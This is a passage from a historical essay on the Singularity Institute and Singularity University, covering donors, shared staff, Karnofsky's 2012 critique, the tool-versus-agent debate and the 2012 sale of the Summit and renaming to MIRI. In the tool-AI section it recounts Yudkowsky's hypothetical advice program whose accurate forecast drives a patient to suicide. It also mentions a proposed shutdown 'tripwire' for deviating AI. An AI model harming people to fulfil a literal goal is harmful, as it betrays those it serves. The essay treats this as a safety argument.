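The Institute depended on donations, and a few people gave most of the money. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000. *SIAI—An Examination* admits that its initial expectation of a broad base of small donors and futurism enthusiasts was "out to lunch". By 2010 the number of individual donors was growing, according to the Institute's staff. The Institute was still fragile. It reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than the Stanford Summit had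 cost, and its reserves would not have covered a year's spending.

The University earned more from its courses than from gifts. Executive courses brought in $1,463,640 in 2011 and cost about half that to run. A new course on the future of medicine also made a modest surplus. The summer programme earned $1,144,437 and cost $1,297,418. Eighty students paying the full $25,000 would have brought in $2 million, so the average student paid little more than half price. The executives' fees in effect helped to pay for the summer students, whose goal was to improve a billion lives. The return also lists $552,706 for faculty and $513,105 for catering.

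The rest came from companies and wealthy individuals. Google was the first corporate sponsor. The design software company Autodesk and the phone company Nokia joined as "corporate founders" in 2010, and the biotechnology company Genentech signed an agreement in 2012. The venture capital firm ePlanet Ventures, the Kauffman Foundation and Diamandis's own X PRIZE Foundation were also early supporters. Some individuals held the title of associate founder. The public copy of the tax return omits donors' names, so it does not show how much any of them gave.

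Google later gave the University $1.5 million a year, but it must have given less in 2009 and 2011, when gifts from all donors totalled $1.26 million and $1.48 million.

NASA was the University's landlord rather than a funder, though a NASA address gave the new school a good deal of prestige. A July 2009 press release from the Singularity Institute (2009) introduced Kurzweil to prospective Summit visitors as co-founder of a university "backed by Google and NASA". The release also suggests that the Institute was happy at this stage to use the University's famous supporters to sell Summit tickets.

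### Did Thiel pay for both?

Thiel was the Institute's best-known donor for years. Myers wrote in 2009 that Thiel had given it more than $100,000, which was correct but understated the total, since his 2007 gift alone was larger than that. Thiel had also offered in 2007 to provide half of a $400,000 matching fund. His gift that year was less than his $200,000 share, so either some of the money arrived in another year or other donors did not take up the whole offer. His foundation's gifts eventually came to more than $1.6 million, rather less than he initially invested in DeepMind.

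Thiel also offered money to the University. In December 2010 he invited wealthy people from Silicon Valley to an evening called "Breakthrough Philanthropy", where eight nonprofits, including the Institute and the University, presented their work. According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*, Thiel's foundation would match whatever the guests gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. The reporter guessed that about 200 people were there, which would have limited the match to $200,000 for each group and $1.6 million in all.

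Even that maximum would have been less than a tenth of the gifts the University received in 2010, though more than a quarter of the Institute's. It is unlikely that every guest gave the full amount to all eight. But just one guest's donation would have obliged Thiel to give the University something, so he probably gave to both.

Thiel almost certainly gave far more to the Institute than to the University. A speaker biography of him published by SMU, a university in Texas, lists the causes he funded, from seasteading (building independent communities at sea) to research on ageing. It includes the Institute's work on AI but not the University. The biography is short and not a complete account of his giving, but it agrees with the rest of the evidence. Thiel supported the Institute year after year, while his one known offer to the University was part of a general appeal.

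According to the Santa Fe Institute, whose own representative spoke that evening, Michael Vassar presented the Singularity Institute and Neil Jacobstein presented the University. Ben Goertzel spoke for the transhumanist association Humanity+ and Christine Peterson for her nanotechnology institute. Diamandis, the University's chairman, represented the X PRIZE Foundation. Vassar, Goertzel, Peterson, Diamandis and Thiel had all taken part in earlier Summits.

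### Kurzweil's seat on the Institute's board

The closest formal tie between the two organisations was Kurzweil. Joshua Fox wrote in *The Singularity Wars* that Kurzweil had served on the Institute's board in the years up to 2010. In the comments he gave the dates as 2007 to 2010, based on Wikipedia and a vague memory of seeing Kurzweil's name on a list. If those dates are right, Kurzweil was a director of the Institute when he founded a school with a confusingly similar name in 2008, and he stayed on the board for about two years afterwards.

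Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director when Fox wrote, replied that Kurzweil had attended one board meeting at most. Based on the minutes, he thought there had been a "miscommunication" between Kurzweil and Tyler Emerson, and that Kurzweil had not known he was on the board for most of his time on it. Muehlhauser added that he had not been there himself.

The minutes are good evidence that Kurzweil missed meetings, but much weaker evidence that he did not know he was on the board. Still, the two points are consistent, and Muehlhauser had little reason to invent a story that made his own organisation look careless. Kurzweil mattered to the Institute as a speaker and a famous name, but his board seat is poor evidence that he helped to run it, because a director who stays away from meetings has hardly any influence, whether or not he knows about his seat.

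He had a real role at the University, but others did the daily work. The 2011 return lists him as a trustee working about two hours a week, and Diamandis as chairman working eight.

### The people who worked on both sides

Bruce Klein and Susan Fonseca-Klein helped to run the 2008 Summit and to launch the University, and the two jobs overlapped. Klein announced the Summit on 29 August, three weeks before the University's founding conference. By February 2009 Fonseca-Klein was the University's chief of staff, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. The 2011 return still lists a payment of $107,733 to her, apparently as a former employee.

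Klein sent his announcement from an address at Novamente, an AI company that was one of the Summit's partners. Goertzel ran Novamente and was also the Institute's director of research at the time. A few months later, Goertzel was among the University's faculty and advisers. He worked easily both with people who mainly feared general AI and with people who mainly looked forward to it.

Jacobstein had the most important job of anyone who moved between the two organisations. He spoke at the 2007 Summit, taught AI at the University and became its president. He earned $227,150 in 2011. The Institute spent $293,547 on all its executives combined that year, so it could hardly have competed for someone like him.

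Barney Pell and Sonia Arrison were trustees of the University by 2011. Pell had spoken at the 2007 Summit, and Powerset, the search company he founded, was a partner of the 2008 Summit. Arrison, who wrote about technology policy and longevity, was an associate founder of the University and spoke at the 2011 Summit.

Nobody in this group except Goertzel had a leading part in the Institute's research. None of the trustees or well-paid staff named in the University's 2011 return belonged to the small team around Yudkowsky that worked on Friendly AI. The University shared people mostly with the Summit, and far fewer with the rest of the Institute.

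### Donors, staff or speakers

Money was the weakest of the connections. The Institute depended on a handful of individuals and the University on fees and companies. Thiel is the only person who can be confidently identified as a donor to both, though there may have been others, since the University's list of donors is not public. The X PRIZE Foundation was a partner of the 2008 Summit and an early supporter of the University, but Summit partners did not necessarily give cash. Several of the 2008 partners were magazines, websites and other nonprofits that could offer little except publicity.

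Shared staff mattered briefly, in 2008 and early 2009, when the University needed people who could organise an event about the future and knew whom to invite. Some people had learned to do this by working on the Summit, which helps to explain how the founders could open a school nine months after their first conference. There is much less evidence of shared staff after the University had its own employees and about five times the Institute's income.

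The largest overlap was among speakers, despite the two organisations' very different aims. The Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist organisation, picked out nine of its own members among the University's first faculty and advisers. At least five of them appeared at a Summit: Kurzweil, Goertzel, Jacobstein, Arrison and Aubrey de Grey, who worked on reversing ageing. These nine are not a fair sample of the faculty, so the share across the whole faculty was probably lower.

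Audiences probably overlapped too, although no attendance list survives to show how much. Over lunch at the 2009 Summit, Myers met two hedge-fund managers who had flown from London because they thought the singularity vital to their long-term investments. A month later, the University began selling executive courses to people like them. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) described the Institute as a "networking center" for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors, a description that would also have fitted the University.

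Sharing speakers required little commitment from anyone. A lecturer could talk about robots at the Summit in October and teach the same material to executives at Ames in November without having to decide whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

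## Why the Institute turned from public events to research, 2010 to 2012

### Famous speakers, few endorsements

Holden Karnofsky ran GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities for donors, and people kept asking him about the Institute. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good, but that he was open to changing his mind and planned to attend the Summit that summer (GiveWell 2010).

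In February 2011 Karnofsky (2011) interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's visiting fellows programme, and some of Murray's colleagues. They described a scattered organisation. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Michael Vassar, the president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of research on confusing subjects such as diet. Other staff were trying to publish papers, partly for prestige, and some worked on the theory of Friendly AI, including how a system could keep the same goal while repeatedly rewriting its own code. This work cost about $500,000 a year, and Thiel had given about $250,000 over the past year. The staff had no immediate plans for more money, though they thought a project to build a Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year.

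Karnofsky accepted that AI might threaten humanity's existence and that a Friendly AI would be enormously valuable, but he doubted that the Institute's team could do much about either. He said that many impressive people were loosely connected with the Institute, for instance as Summit speakers, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission. He suggested that the staff prove their ability by selling something harmless, such as speech recognition software. They replied that useful knowledge about AI could help somebody else build a dangerous AI first. This reply was consistent with their beliefs, but it left outsiders with little evidence of their ability.

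Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, was already a donor. In an exchange that May, published as Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), he called the Summit valuable as a place to discuss and spread the Institute's ideas. He also wanted more research that would make AI safer to develop. His example was a hidden "tripwire" that would shut an AI down if its behaviour departed from the norm.

### A new director and a plan

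Luke Muehlhauser joined the Singularity Institute as an intern in April 2011, with no management experience, and was its executive director by November. He and another intern, Louie Helm, did much of the work on the strategic plan that the Institute published in August. The plan put research on Friendly AI first and proposed handing the Institute's rationality training to a separate organisation.

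The Institute had begun to teach rationality because its writing about technology was not attracting enough people who could think sensibly about the future. Yudkowsky therefore spent several years writing about reasoning, much of it on LessWrong. In 2011 the Institute also ran two training camps. Teaching rationality was an indirect way to recruit AI researchers, and it could easily have displaced the Institute's other work. One reader of the plan imagined a self-supporting programme in every major city, which would be wonderful but would leave the staff little time for anything else.

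In the plan, the Institute kept the Summit and considered taking it abroad, perhaps to Australia, if it could do so at a profit. In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), a reader asked why the Institute wasn't giving up the Summit too if it wanted to concentrate on Friendly AI. The reply was that this might happen at some point, but that rationality training came first. So in August 2011 the Institute wanted to do more research but had not decided to stop holding public events.

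Readers pressed harder in November, when Muehlhauser invited questions in *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute*. One wrote that "essentially no academics" believed the Institute was doing high-quality research. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, replied that he did. Another participant reported that David Chalmers thought highly of the Institute's work on decision theory but was frustrated that it had not done more to explain that work to academics. Someone else pointed out that years of LessWrong had not produced one full-time Friendly AI researcher. The reply was that there had not been much of a team for such a person to join. A reader also asked about the Summit, which he or she considered successful but mostly unconnected with the Institute's long-term goals.

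The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) took over the training in 2012. LessWrong's readers helped choose its name. By July it had its own website and charitable status. MIRI's *Summer Challenge* (2012), a fundraising appeal, let donors reserve their gifts for CFAR and was also meant to raise money for that autumn's Summit.

### The appeal for a new name

Muehlhauser went back to LessWrong in 2012 to ask for names that the Institute itself might use. To explain the problem with its current name, he said that a potential supporter had found the Institute's website and sent its short research summary to an AI researcher, asking whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the summary, which did not mention accelerating change. Muehlhauser added that the Institute's own researchers tended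 to have no firm view on Moore's law. A friend of his in Britain avoided the word "singularity" when discussing AI risk, because people there thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental."

He blamed the success of *The Singularity Is Near*, which had led most people to associate the word "singularity" with accelerating change. The Institute could have explained that there were three schools of thought and that it belonged to a different one, but someone in the discussion pointed out that a sceptic could dismiss the distinction as a doctrinal squabble among people obsessed with technology curves.

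Other LessWrong users had similar stories. One knew a distinguished academic who had dismissed the Institute because of its name, and another had met someone who thought the Institute did nothing but run the Summit. In a separate discussion, a commenter wrote that academics often could not tell the Institute from Singularity University. According to the commenter, they regarded a two-month course for $25,000 as "some sort of scam" and Kurzweil's ideas as naive, and assumed the Institute was responsible for all of it. A second commenter was often embarrassed to say the Institute's full name.

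Muehlhauser's suggestions included the Center for AI Safety, A.I. Impacts Research, the I.J. Good Institute and Beneficial Architectures Research. Readers liked the Center for AI Safety best. They said that few people outside LessWrong had heard of Good, and that Beneficial Architectures sounded like a group that studied earthquakes. Other organisations later used the names Center for AI Safety and AI Impacts.

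Several readers wanted to keep the old name. It distinguished the Institute from the many academic centres for AI, and people interested in Kurzweil's singularity would come across it. Some of those people were clever and comfortable with strange ideas, which made them good recruits. One reader thought that Helm had arrived this way. Muehlhauser later confirmed, in the comments on *The Singularity Wars*, that Helm had come through the Institute's writing about AI, but not that the name had played a part. Another reader feared that donors who wanted AI sooner would stop giving. One proposal was to leave the name with the Summit and start a new organisation for AI risk.

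One objector asked whether there was any rigorous evidence, since the Institute seemed to be considering an expensive and risky change because of a few anecdotes. This was a reasonable complaint, and Muehlhauser had proposed some market testing. But people who dismiss an organisation because of its name seldom write in to say so, so without a survey the Institute could expect to hear only scattered stories. The LessWrong readers who defended the name were people it had not driven away. The anecdotes can't show how many supporters the Institute lost, but they make it likely that the name did harm among academics.

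Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute would almost certainly not change its name within the next year. It did so in January 2013.

### Karnofsky's case against Friendly AI

On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) published a much longer assessment on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He still took existential risk seriously as a cause, but he thought the Institute's plan might make an AI disaster more likely.

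He asked his readers to suppose that the Institute had designed an AI with goals it believed safe, written a proof, and asked 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The designers might translate their values into mathematics wrongly, or the values might lead to catastrophe even if translated correctly. The AI might also have a false picture of the world. The plan had to work the first time, and complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them.

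Karnofsky believed it would be safer to build advanced AI as what he called a tool than as an agent. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, but does not drive the car. An agent makes the same kind of calculation and then carries out the best-scoring action itself. Programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so he expected that even a very advanced AI could run as a tool. People could then use it to study and test designs for a safe agent. He complained that the Institute had simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent.

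He also doubted that theory written in 2012 would be relevant when general AI arrived, because specialised AI systems would have changed the world so much by then. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered that a program that only gives advice is easy to describe in English but hard to specify in mathematics. It can't examine every possible plan, so it needs a way to find good ones, and people may be unable to follow its reasons. A full justification of one of Deep Blue's chess moves, for example, would have to show a tree of billions of possible sequences. The designers might therefore instruct the program to choose advice that people understand and that turns out to be accurate.

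Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will soon die and that nothing can prevent it. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would need much the same specialists as building a safe agent.

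He was less convincing about the 90 per cent. He said he did not expect a proof to guarantee safety, only to give the AI a chance of working. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many capable people would miss something. Karnofsky could not know, and had admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. But his worry about a plan that nobody can test does not depend on the exact number.

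In the comments, the two discussed a more precise case, AIXI, which is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Karnofsky proposed a program that would work out AIXI's best course of action, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the advice looked safe, and only then follow it. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensory input, so it can only pursue goals defined in terms of that input. Nobody knew how to give it a goal in the outside world, even in a toy universe with very simple rules. He wanted mathematicians to work on this problem, among others.

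### Would people build tools or agents?

Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without asking anyone. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program buys shares within microseconds. Muehlhauser argued in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that agents would be so useful that somebody would build one. Even if six careful teams stopped at tools, he wrote, a seventh could destroy the world. A system administrator who commented under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described often starting at work with a program that answered a question, then letting it act on the answers once they proved reliable, so that it would need as little human attention as possible.

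Eleven years later, a participant in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged that both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI systems had become far more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted but were still "extremely non-agentic". The second point is now out of date, because companies have turned the same kind of model into agents that work through long tasks on their own. Karnofsky was right that a very capable system can run as a tool, though Muehlhauser and the administrator were also right that people would go on to build agents.

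### Karnofsky's doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky thought that an organisation making such important claims would have won better endorsements by then if it had argued well. The Institute's supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil. He had watched both speak at Summits and concluded that they disagreed with the Institute, because Thiel wanted faster innovation in general and Kurzweil trusted transparency and strong institutions to keep AI safe. He suspected they might support the Institute because of the Summit. He was probably right about Thiel's views, since Thiel feared a late singularity more than a dangerous one, but he was less fair to Kurzweil, who had told the 2009 Summit that people needed Friendly AI.

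The other complaints were about competence. The Institute wanted to solve Friendly AI, but its core staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books. Many of its supporters believed they were unusually rational, but Karnofsky saw no achievements to justify this. The 2009 theft had cost the Institute 22 per cent of that year's budget, which suggested bad hiring or weak controls. He thought withholding money would probably do more for the Institute's mission than donating, because the loss might force it to improve.

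Muehlhauser had read a draft and generally agreed with the criticism of the Institute's past competence. In the comments he recalled telephoning its advisers after he became director. Most were pleased, and said that nobody from the Institute had asked them for advice before. Several of his reforms came straight from a beginner's guide to running a charity. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would do it had not succeeded either. Anna Salamon later wrote in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* (2016) that under Muehlhauser a simple structure had replaced "chaos".

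The two men defended themselves on other points. Yudkowsky said that the board had reported the theft even though it expected donors to punish the Institute for doing so. He had read that embezzlers often move through many charities before one is willing to accept the embarrassment of reporting them. Muehlhauser said that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and brilliant mathematicians who cared about the problem. The Institute had neither, so it had concentrated on building a movement that could provide both. He counted the Summit as a success because it had brought in Chalmers and also Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member.

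Karnofsky had enjoyed the Summit but did not think such results were enough. He also warned that the more broadly the Institute described its mission, the more impressive it would have to be. If it worked on one narrow problem, outsiders could at least check whether it was making progress.

### The mathematics workshop

In July 2012 Muehlhauser reported in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* that the Institute had published more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. He also reported that raising money was hard and that one donor had failed to pay a promised $46,000. Supporters were anxious to see the Institute shift from movement-building to Friendly AI research. He wrote that he had been "fighting for" this shift since he became director, and that the separation of CFAR was a large part of it.

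The Institute tried the new approach from 11 to 17 November 2012, a month after the last Summit. Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz spent the week working on a single mathematical problem at its Berkeley headquarters. The organisers mainly wanted to learn how large such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. They had thought a significant result was possible but unlikely. The participants estimated that their results were worth one to three papers.

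Their result concerned a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s. Tarski proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it could also express the sentence "this sentence is false", which would be true exactly if it were false. The workshop produced a logic that gives every sentence a probability and can also express statements about those probabilities.

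A similar paradox threatens this logic. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than one half", and suppose that the system has exact access to its own probabilities. If it assigns G a probability below one half, then G is true, so it should assign G a probability of 1. If it assigns G one half or more, then G is false, so it should assign G a probability of 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

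The solution is to let the system determine its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but never exactly. It can then give G a probability of exactly one half. It can determine that this probability is within a billionth of one half, for example, but not whether it is below one half. This matters for Friendly AI because a system that redesigns itself has to judge whether to trust a successor that reasons the same way, and ordinary logic makes it hard for any system to show that its own reasoning is reliable. The workshop had shown that a limitation of ordinary logic was less absolute than it looked, but it had not solved the problem of trusting a successor.

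In December Muehlhauser announced the change of direction in the Singularity Institute's newsletter. For twelve years the organisation had mainly built a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. Muehlhauser wrote that it could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." He based this on the size of the community, which now included qualified researchers whom the Institute could hire if it could afford them. The same newsletter asked for donations.

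### Confusion, criticism or mathematics

The documents give the most support to the explanation that the Institute wanted to do mathematical research. This aim was already in the strategic plan nine months before Karnofsky's critique, and even in 2006 Emerson had described publicity as a way to attract gifted researchers. Explaining the decision in April, MIRI (2013) wrote that more outreach might add little, because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had recently increased its own outreach on AI, a centre at Cambridge was beginning to do the same, and both had a prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI also argued that a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing anyone's views about AI. When MIRI posted a draft of a recent result, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, commented on it within hours.

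These explanations come from the organisation itself, and any charity would rather attribute a change like this to its success than to its critics being right. But the order of events supports its account. "Hire" is a little too strong, because MIRI wrote that it might not take on any mathematicians in 2013, partly for lack of money, and that it preferred to learn from small workshops at about $5,000 each.

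Outside criticism mattered more to how the Institute was run. It also worried donors. In August 2011 one donor who had given $500 in January was so disappointed by the GiveWell interviews that they did not intend to give again, then read the strategic plan and sent another $500. But Karnofsky mainly argued that Friendly AI theory was probably useless and possibly harmful, and the Institute responded by doing more of it. It accepted his complaint that it spent too little time on its stated purpose, a problem Muehlhauser had already been trying to correct.

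Confusion with Kurzweil and the University explains the new name, which would "reduce brand confusion" according to the December newsletter. It does not explain the new strategy, but the confusion did more harm as the strategy changed. A name that attracted futurists had been useful when the Institute sold conference tickets. The Institute now needed to interest academic mathematicians, and academics were the people most likely to stop reading when they saw the word "singularity".

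## The sale of the Summit and the new name, December 2012 to January 2013

### The terms

The University approached the Institute first, offering to buy the Summit in late 2011, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), at about the time Muehlhauser became the Institute's director. In *2013 in Review*, MIRI's account of its outreach, he recalled that the Institute decided to negotiate in mid-2012 and would have kept running the Summit if the University had not bought it. The deal closed in December 2012, so the Institute was still negotiating the sale when it held the Summit that October.

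Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase of the Summit in a press release on 6 December. The Singularity Institute told its supporters the same day in a fundraising appeal, MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012), and gave more detail in its newsletter later that month.

| Term | University's press release | Institute's December announcements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Summit | Passes to the University, which will expand it | Passes to the University |
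| The Institute's brand | Passes to the University | No mention of a transfer |
| The singularity.org domain | Passes to the University | No mention, but the Institute will launch a new website |
| The Institute's name | Will change, to prevent confusion | Will change as part of the deal, to reduce confusion |
| Later Summits | Institute will co-produce some of them | Institute will co-produce some of them |
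| Money | No price; payment will help the Institute's technical research grow | No price; most of it goes into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team |

The two versions are compatible but present the name differently. The University described the Institute's brand as property that it was buying. In its newsletter, the Institute told donors only that it would change its name to avoid confusion, which makes the change sound like a courtesy. It did not tell them that it had sold the name.

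The promise to co-produce later Summits meant little. Muehlhauser wrote that it would take "minimal effort" and that the University would decide when to hold them. No published term required the University to keep AI risk on the programme. The people who knew how to run the conference were also leaving. Michael Vassar had resigned as president more than a year earlier, though he stayed on the board. Amy Willey, who had organised the last three Summits, moved to Michigan at the end of 2012. Michael Anissimov left in January because of the sale and a change in communications strategy, according to a newsletter quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

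The Institute had moved its main website to singularity.org only in the second half of June 2012, at about the time it decided to negotiate. It opened a replacement at intelligence.org the following February. The old address forwarded visitors to the new one until at least 4 July 2013, and the University was running singularity.org by 4 August. The Institute's site had averaged 14,843 visitors a month at the old address, and it averaged 28,613 a month at the new one over the rest of 2013. Some of those visitors must have been forwarded, but losing the more memorable address evidently did the Institute no great harm.

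Days before the announcement, the University had also bought Singularity Hub, a popular website about new technology. *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012), on the technology blog 33rd Square, interpreted the two purchases as an effort to merge the various Singularity brands. That seems right. Joshua Fox had heard graduates of the University say that they "were at Singularity" last week, as other people might say they were at Harvard. Since graduates were already calling the school "Singularity", it had good reason not to want other organisations using the name.

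### What the University paid

Neither side disclosed the price, but the Institute's tax returns allow an estimate. ProPublica reproduces the line from those returns for gains and losses on the sale of assets.

| Year | Sales of assets | Investment income | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | $0 | $5 | $439,831 |
| 2011 | $0 | $11 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $332,324 | $481 | $752,290 |
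| 2013 | $365,806 | $22,876 | $1,778,189 |

The sales for 2012 and 2013 add up to $698,130. ProPublica's summary does not identify what the Institute sold, but the Summit and the brand were the only valuable things it is known to have sold. Shares or bonds are an unlikely source of the $332,324 gain in 2012, because the Institute's investments earned only $481 that year.

According to Siviq, which reproduces the 2014 return, the Institute used cash accounting until that year, so it recorded money when it arrived rather than when it was owed. The returns would therefore show two payments if the University paid part of the price in December 2012 and the rest in 2013.

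The 2013 figure is less certain because of a gift of cryptocurrency. Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple payment network, gave MIRI an amount of the currency XRP worth $525,000 at the time. MIRI's fundraising review, *2013 in Review* (2014), records that by 27 March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of it for roughly $227,000. Some of those sales may have happened in 2013, but MIRI's balance sheet at the end of that year showed $512,105 in miscellaneous securities, close to the original value of the gift. If that entry is the XRP, MIRI had sold very little of it by then, and most of the $365,806 came from something else.

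The University therefore probably paid about $700,000. If all $227,000 from the cryptocurrency came in 2013 and MIRI counted it as a sale of assets, the University would have paid about $471,000. Both estimates assume that the Institute had nothing else of value to sell.

The $700,000 sale price was less than a sixth of the University's 2011 income but a large sum for the Institute. It was almost exactly what the Institute, by then renamed MIRI, spent in 2013, and more than twice what the 2012 Summit had brought in before costs. The Institute could also expect to recover some of the lost ticket income as donations, because some supporters had been buying tickets in place of all or part of a donation.

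Since most of the money went into the separate fund, the Institute still had to ask donors to pay for its daily operations. The appeal of 6 December offered to match gifts up to $115,000 by 5 January. By 9 January supporters had given $93,000 and the Institute had moved the deadline to 20 January. It seems to have saved the proceeds of the sale, since its net assets rose by about $1.35 million between the end of 2011 and the end of 2013, more than the estimated price and the XRP gift combined.

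### How each side explained the sale

Rob Nail, the University's chief executive, presented the Summit as an addition to the University's teaching, "innovation pipeline" and international network. The University planned a larger conference based on the subjects it already taught. AI and robotics would be one of eight tracks, along with energy and the environment, biotechnology, medicine and neuroscience, networks and computing, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship, and design. The same press release called the Summit one of the premier conferences on AI. By 2012 that already overstated the Summit's focus on AI, since most of the talks after 2007 had been about other subjects. The University's plan would have made this broader programme official.

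In the release, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the Institute began to study self-improving AI, and that the new name would prevent confusion between the two organisations. A few months earlier he had told LessWrong that researchers dismissed the Institute because its name made them think of Kurzweil. That reason would have been awkward to repeat in a press release from a university whose chancellor was Kurzweil. Muehlhauser also announced that the Institute wanted to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

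He was more businesslike with his own supporters. In the January newsletter he called the sale the nonprofit equivalent of a "successful exit", the term for start-up founders selling their company at a good price. He credited Vassar, who had built the Summit into something the University wanted to buy. He wrote that the University had gained "a key asset in the singularity brand space", a description closer to the University's own account of the deal than anything in the December newsletter.

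The two parties gave different accounts of who founded the Summit. The University's release credits the Institute at the beginning and Kurzweil and Thiel at the end, while the Institute's newsletter credits only the Institute.

### Choosing the name MIRI

On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The first reason it gave was the agreement with Singularity University. The others came from what it called market research, which seems to have consisted largely of asking researchers what they thought of possible names.

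The researchers told the Institute that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also pointed out that an organisation's work can change, so a general name lasts longer. The Institute expected complaints that "MIRI" did not explain what it did, but called this "a feature, not a bug." It cited respected places with equally general names, including the Stanford AI Laboratory, the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study. The new name was easy to spell and pronounce, and it suited an organisation moving towards technical research. However, somebody else owned miri.org.

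The announcement does not give the number of researchers or the questions they answered, so readers cannot judge how good the research was. The advice itself was sensible for an organisation that wanted to hire mathematicians. It also helps explain why the Institute passed over Center for AI Safety, the suggestion LessWrong's readers had liked best in 2012. A name with "safety" in it implies a position on AI, and a researcher who did not yet share that position might hesitate to put it on a CV. The examples are less convincing. A plain name works for a laboratory at Stanford because the university is well known, but a small, little-known organisation with a plain name has to explain itself every time.

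The announcement also stated that the mission remained "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", but the wording in the Institute's tax returns changed that year. From 2010 to 2012 the stated purpose was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, to encourage research on it, and to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology in general. The new version, which Timelines quotes, drops the general point about survival and concentrates on the effects of smarter-than-human intelligence. It also includes building such an intelligence "as necessary", with humane and stable goals, an ambition the Institute already had in 2006.

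Most of the supporters who discussed the name online approved of it. Several said that "singularity" had come to sound unscientific or had lost its meaning. One said that when he mentioned the Singularity Institute in a pub, anyone who recognised the word thought of Kurzweil. Another reported that almost everyone who did not know the two organisations well, including nearly every journalist, had mixed them up. People also liked "machine intelligence" because it sounded less worn than "artificial intelligence" and seemed to refer more to general intelligence than to specialised programs.

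The objections were mild. One reader found the name awkward to say aloud and proposed Institute for the Research of Machine Intelligence. Another thought it adequate but uninspiring. A third disliked the change but suspected that this was only nostalgia. Someone suggested checking by imagining that the organisation had always been called MIRI and was now proposing to become the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Few people would vote for that. The person who suggested the test admitted that it was slightly unfair to the old name, because keeping any name for a long time has some value.

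One reader searched for "Miri" and found an episode of *Star Trek* in which a disease has killed all the adults on a planet. The surviving children believe they are immune, and the crew have to convince them of the danger before it is too late. The Institute's staff said they had not known the plot when they chose the name.

### Fox's account

Two weeks after the announcement, Fox published *The Singularity Wars*, a short history of the two organisations for people who confused them. He was a research associate of MIRI and so not a neutral observer, although he described the opinions as strictly his own. He had heard no squabbling between the two, only confusion among outsiders. He thought that groups with nearly the same name and very different aims might have been expected to fight, like the rival liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*.

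He was especially pleased that the University had paid for the name and the Summit, when the Institute could simply have given up the name and closed the conference. "Coase rules!" he wrote, referring to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if it is clear who owns something and bargaining costs little, people will trade until it belongs to whoever values it most. If the name and the conference were worth, say, $300,000 to the Institute and $1 million to the University, any price between those figures would leave both better off than a quarrel or a stalemate.

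The theory describes the outcome well, but its conditions were only partly met. Ownership of "Singularity" was unclear. The Institute had used the word eight years before the University, but the University had used it since 2008 without any known objection. The bargaining was not especially quick either, since a year passed between the first approach and the sale. The Institute had also been thinking about dropping its name anyway, because it put off academics. By 2012 the name on its own may have been a liability to the Institute, in which case the University paid for something the Institute might soon have abandoned.

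Fox also approved of the new name, though he thought it too broad, because any group trying to build AI could use it, while MIRI's purpose was to make an intelligence explosion less likely to go badly. But he was glad to see the end of "artificial intelligence", a term that had been taboo in the software industry since the early 1990s, when AI had fallen short of what was promised. Fox had worked at a software company where nobody used the term even internally, though one of the founders had a master's degree in AI. Within a year, however, Google had bought DeepMind, and companies were competing to call their products AI.

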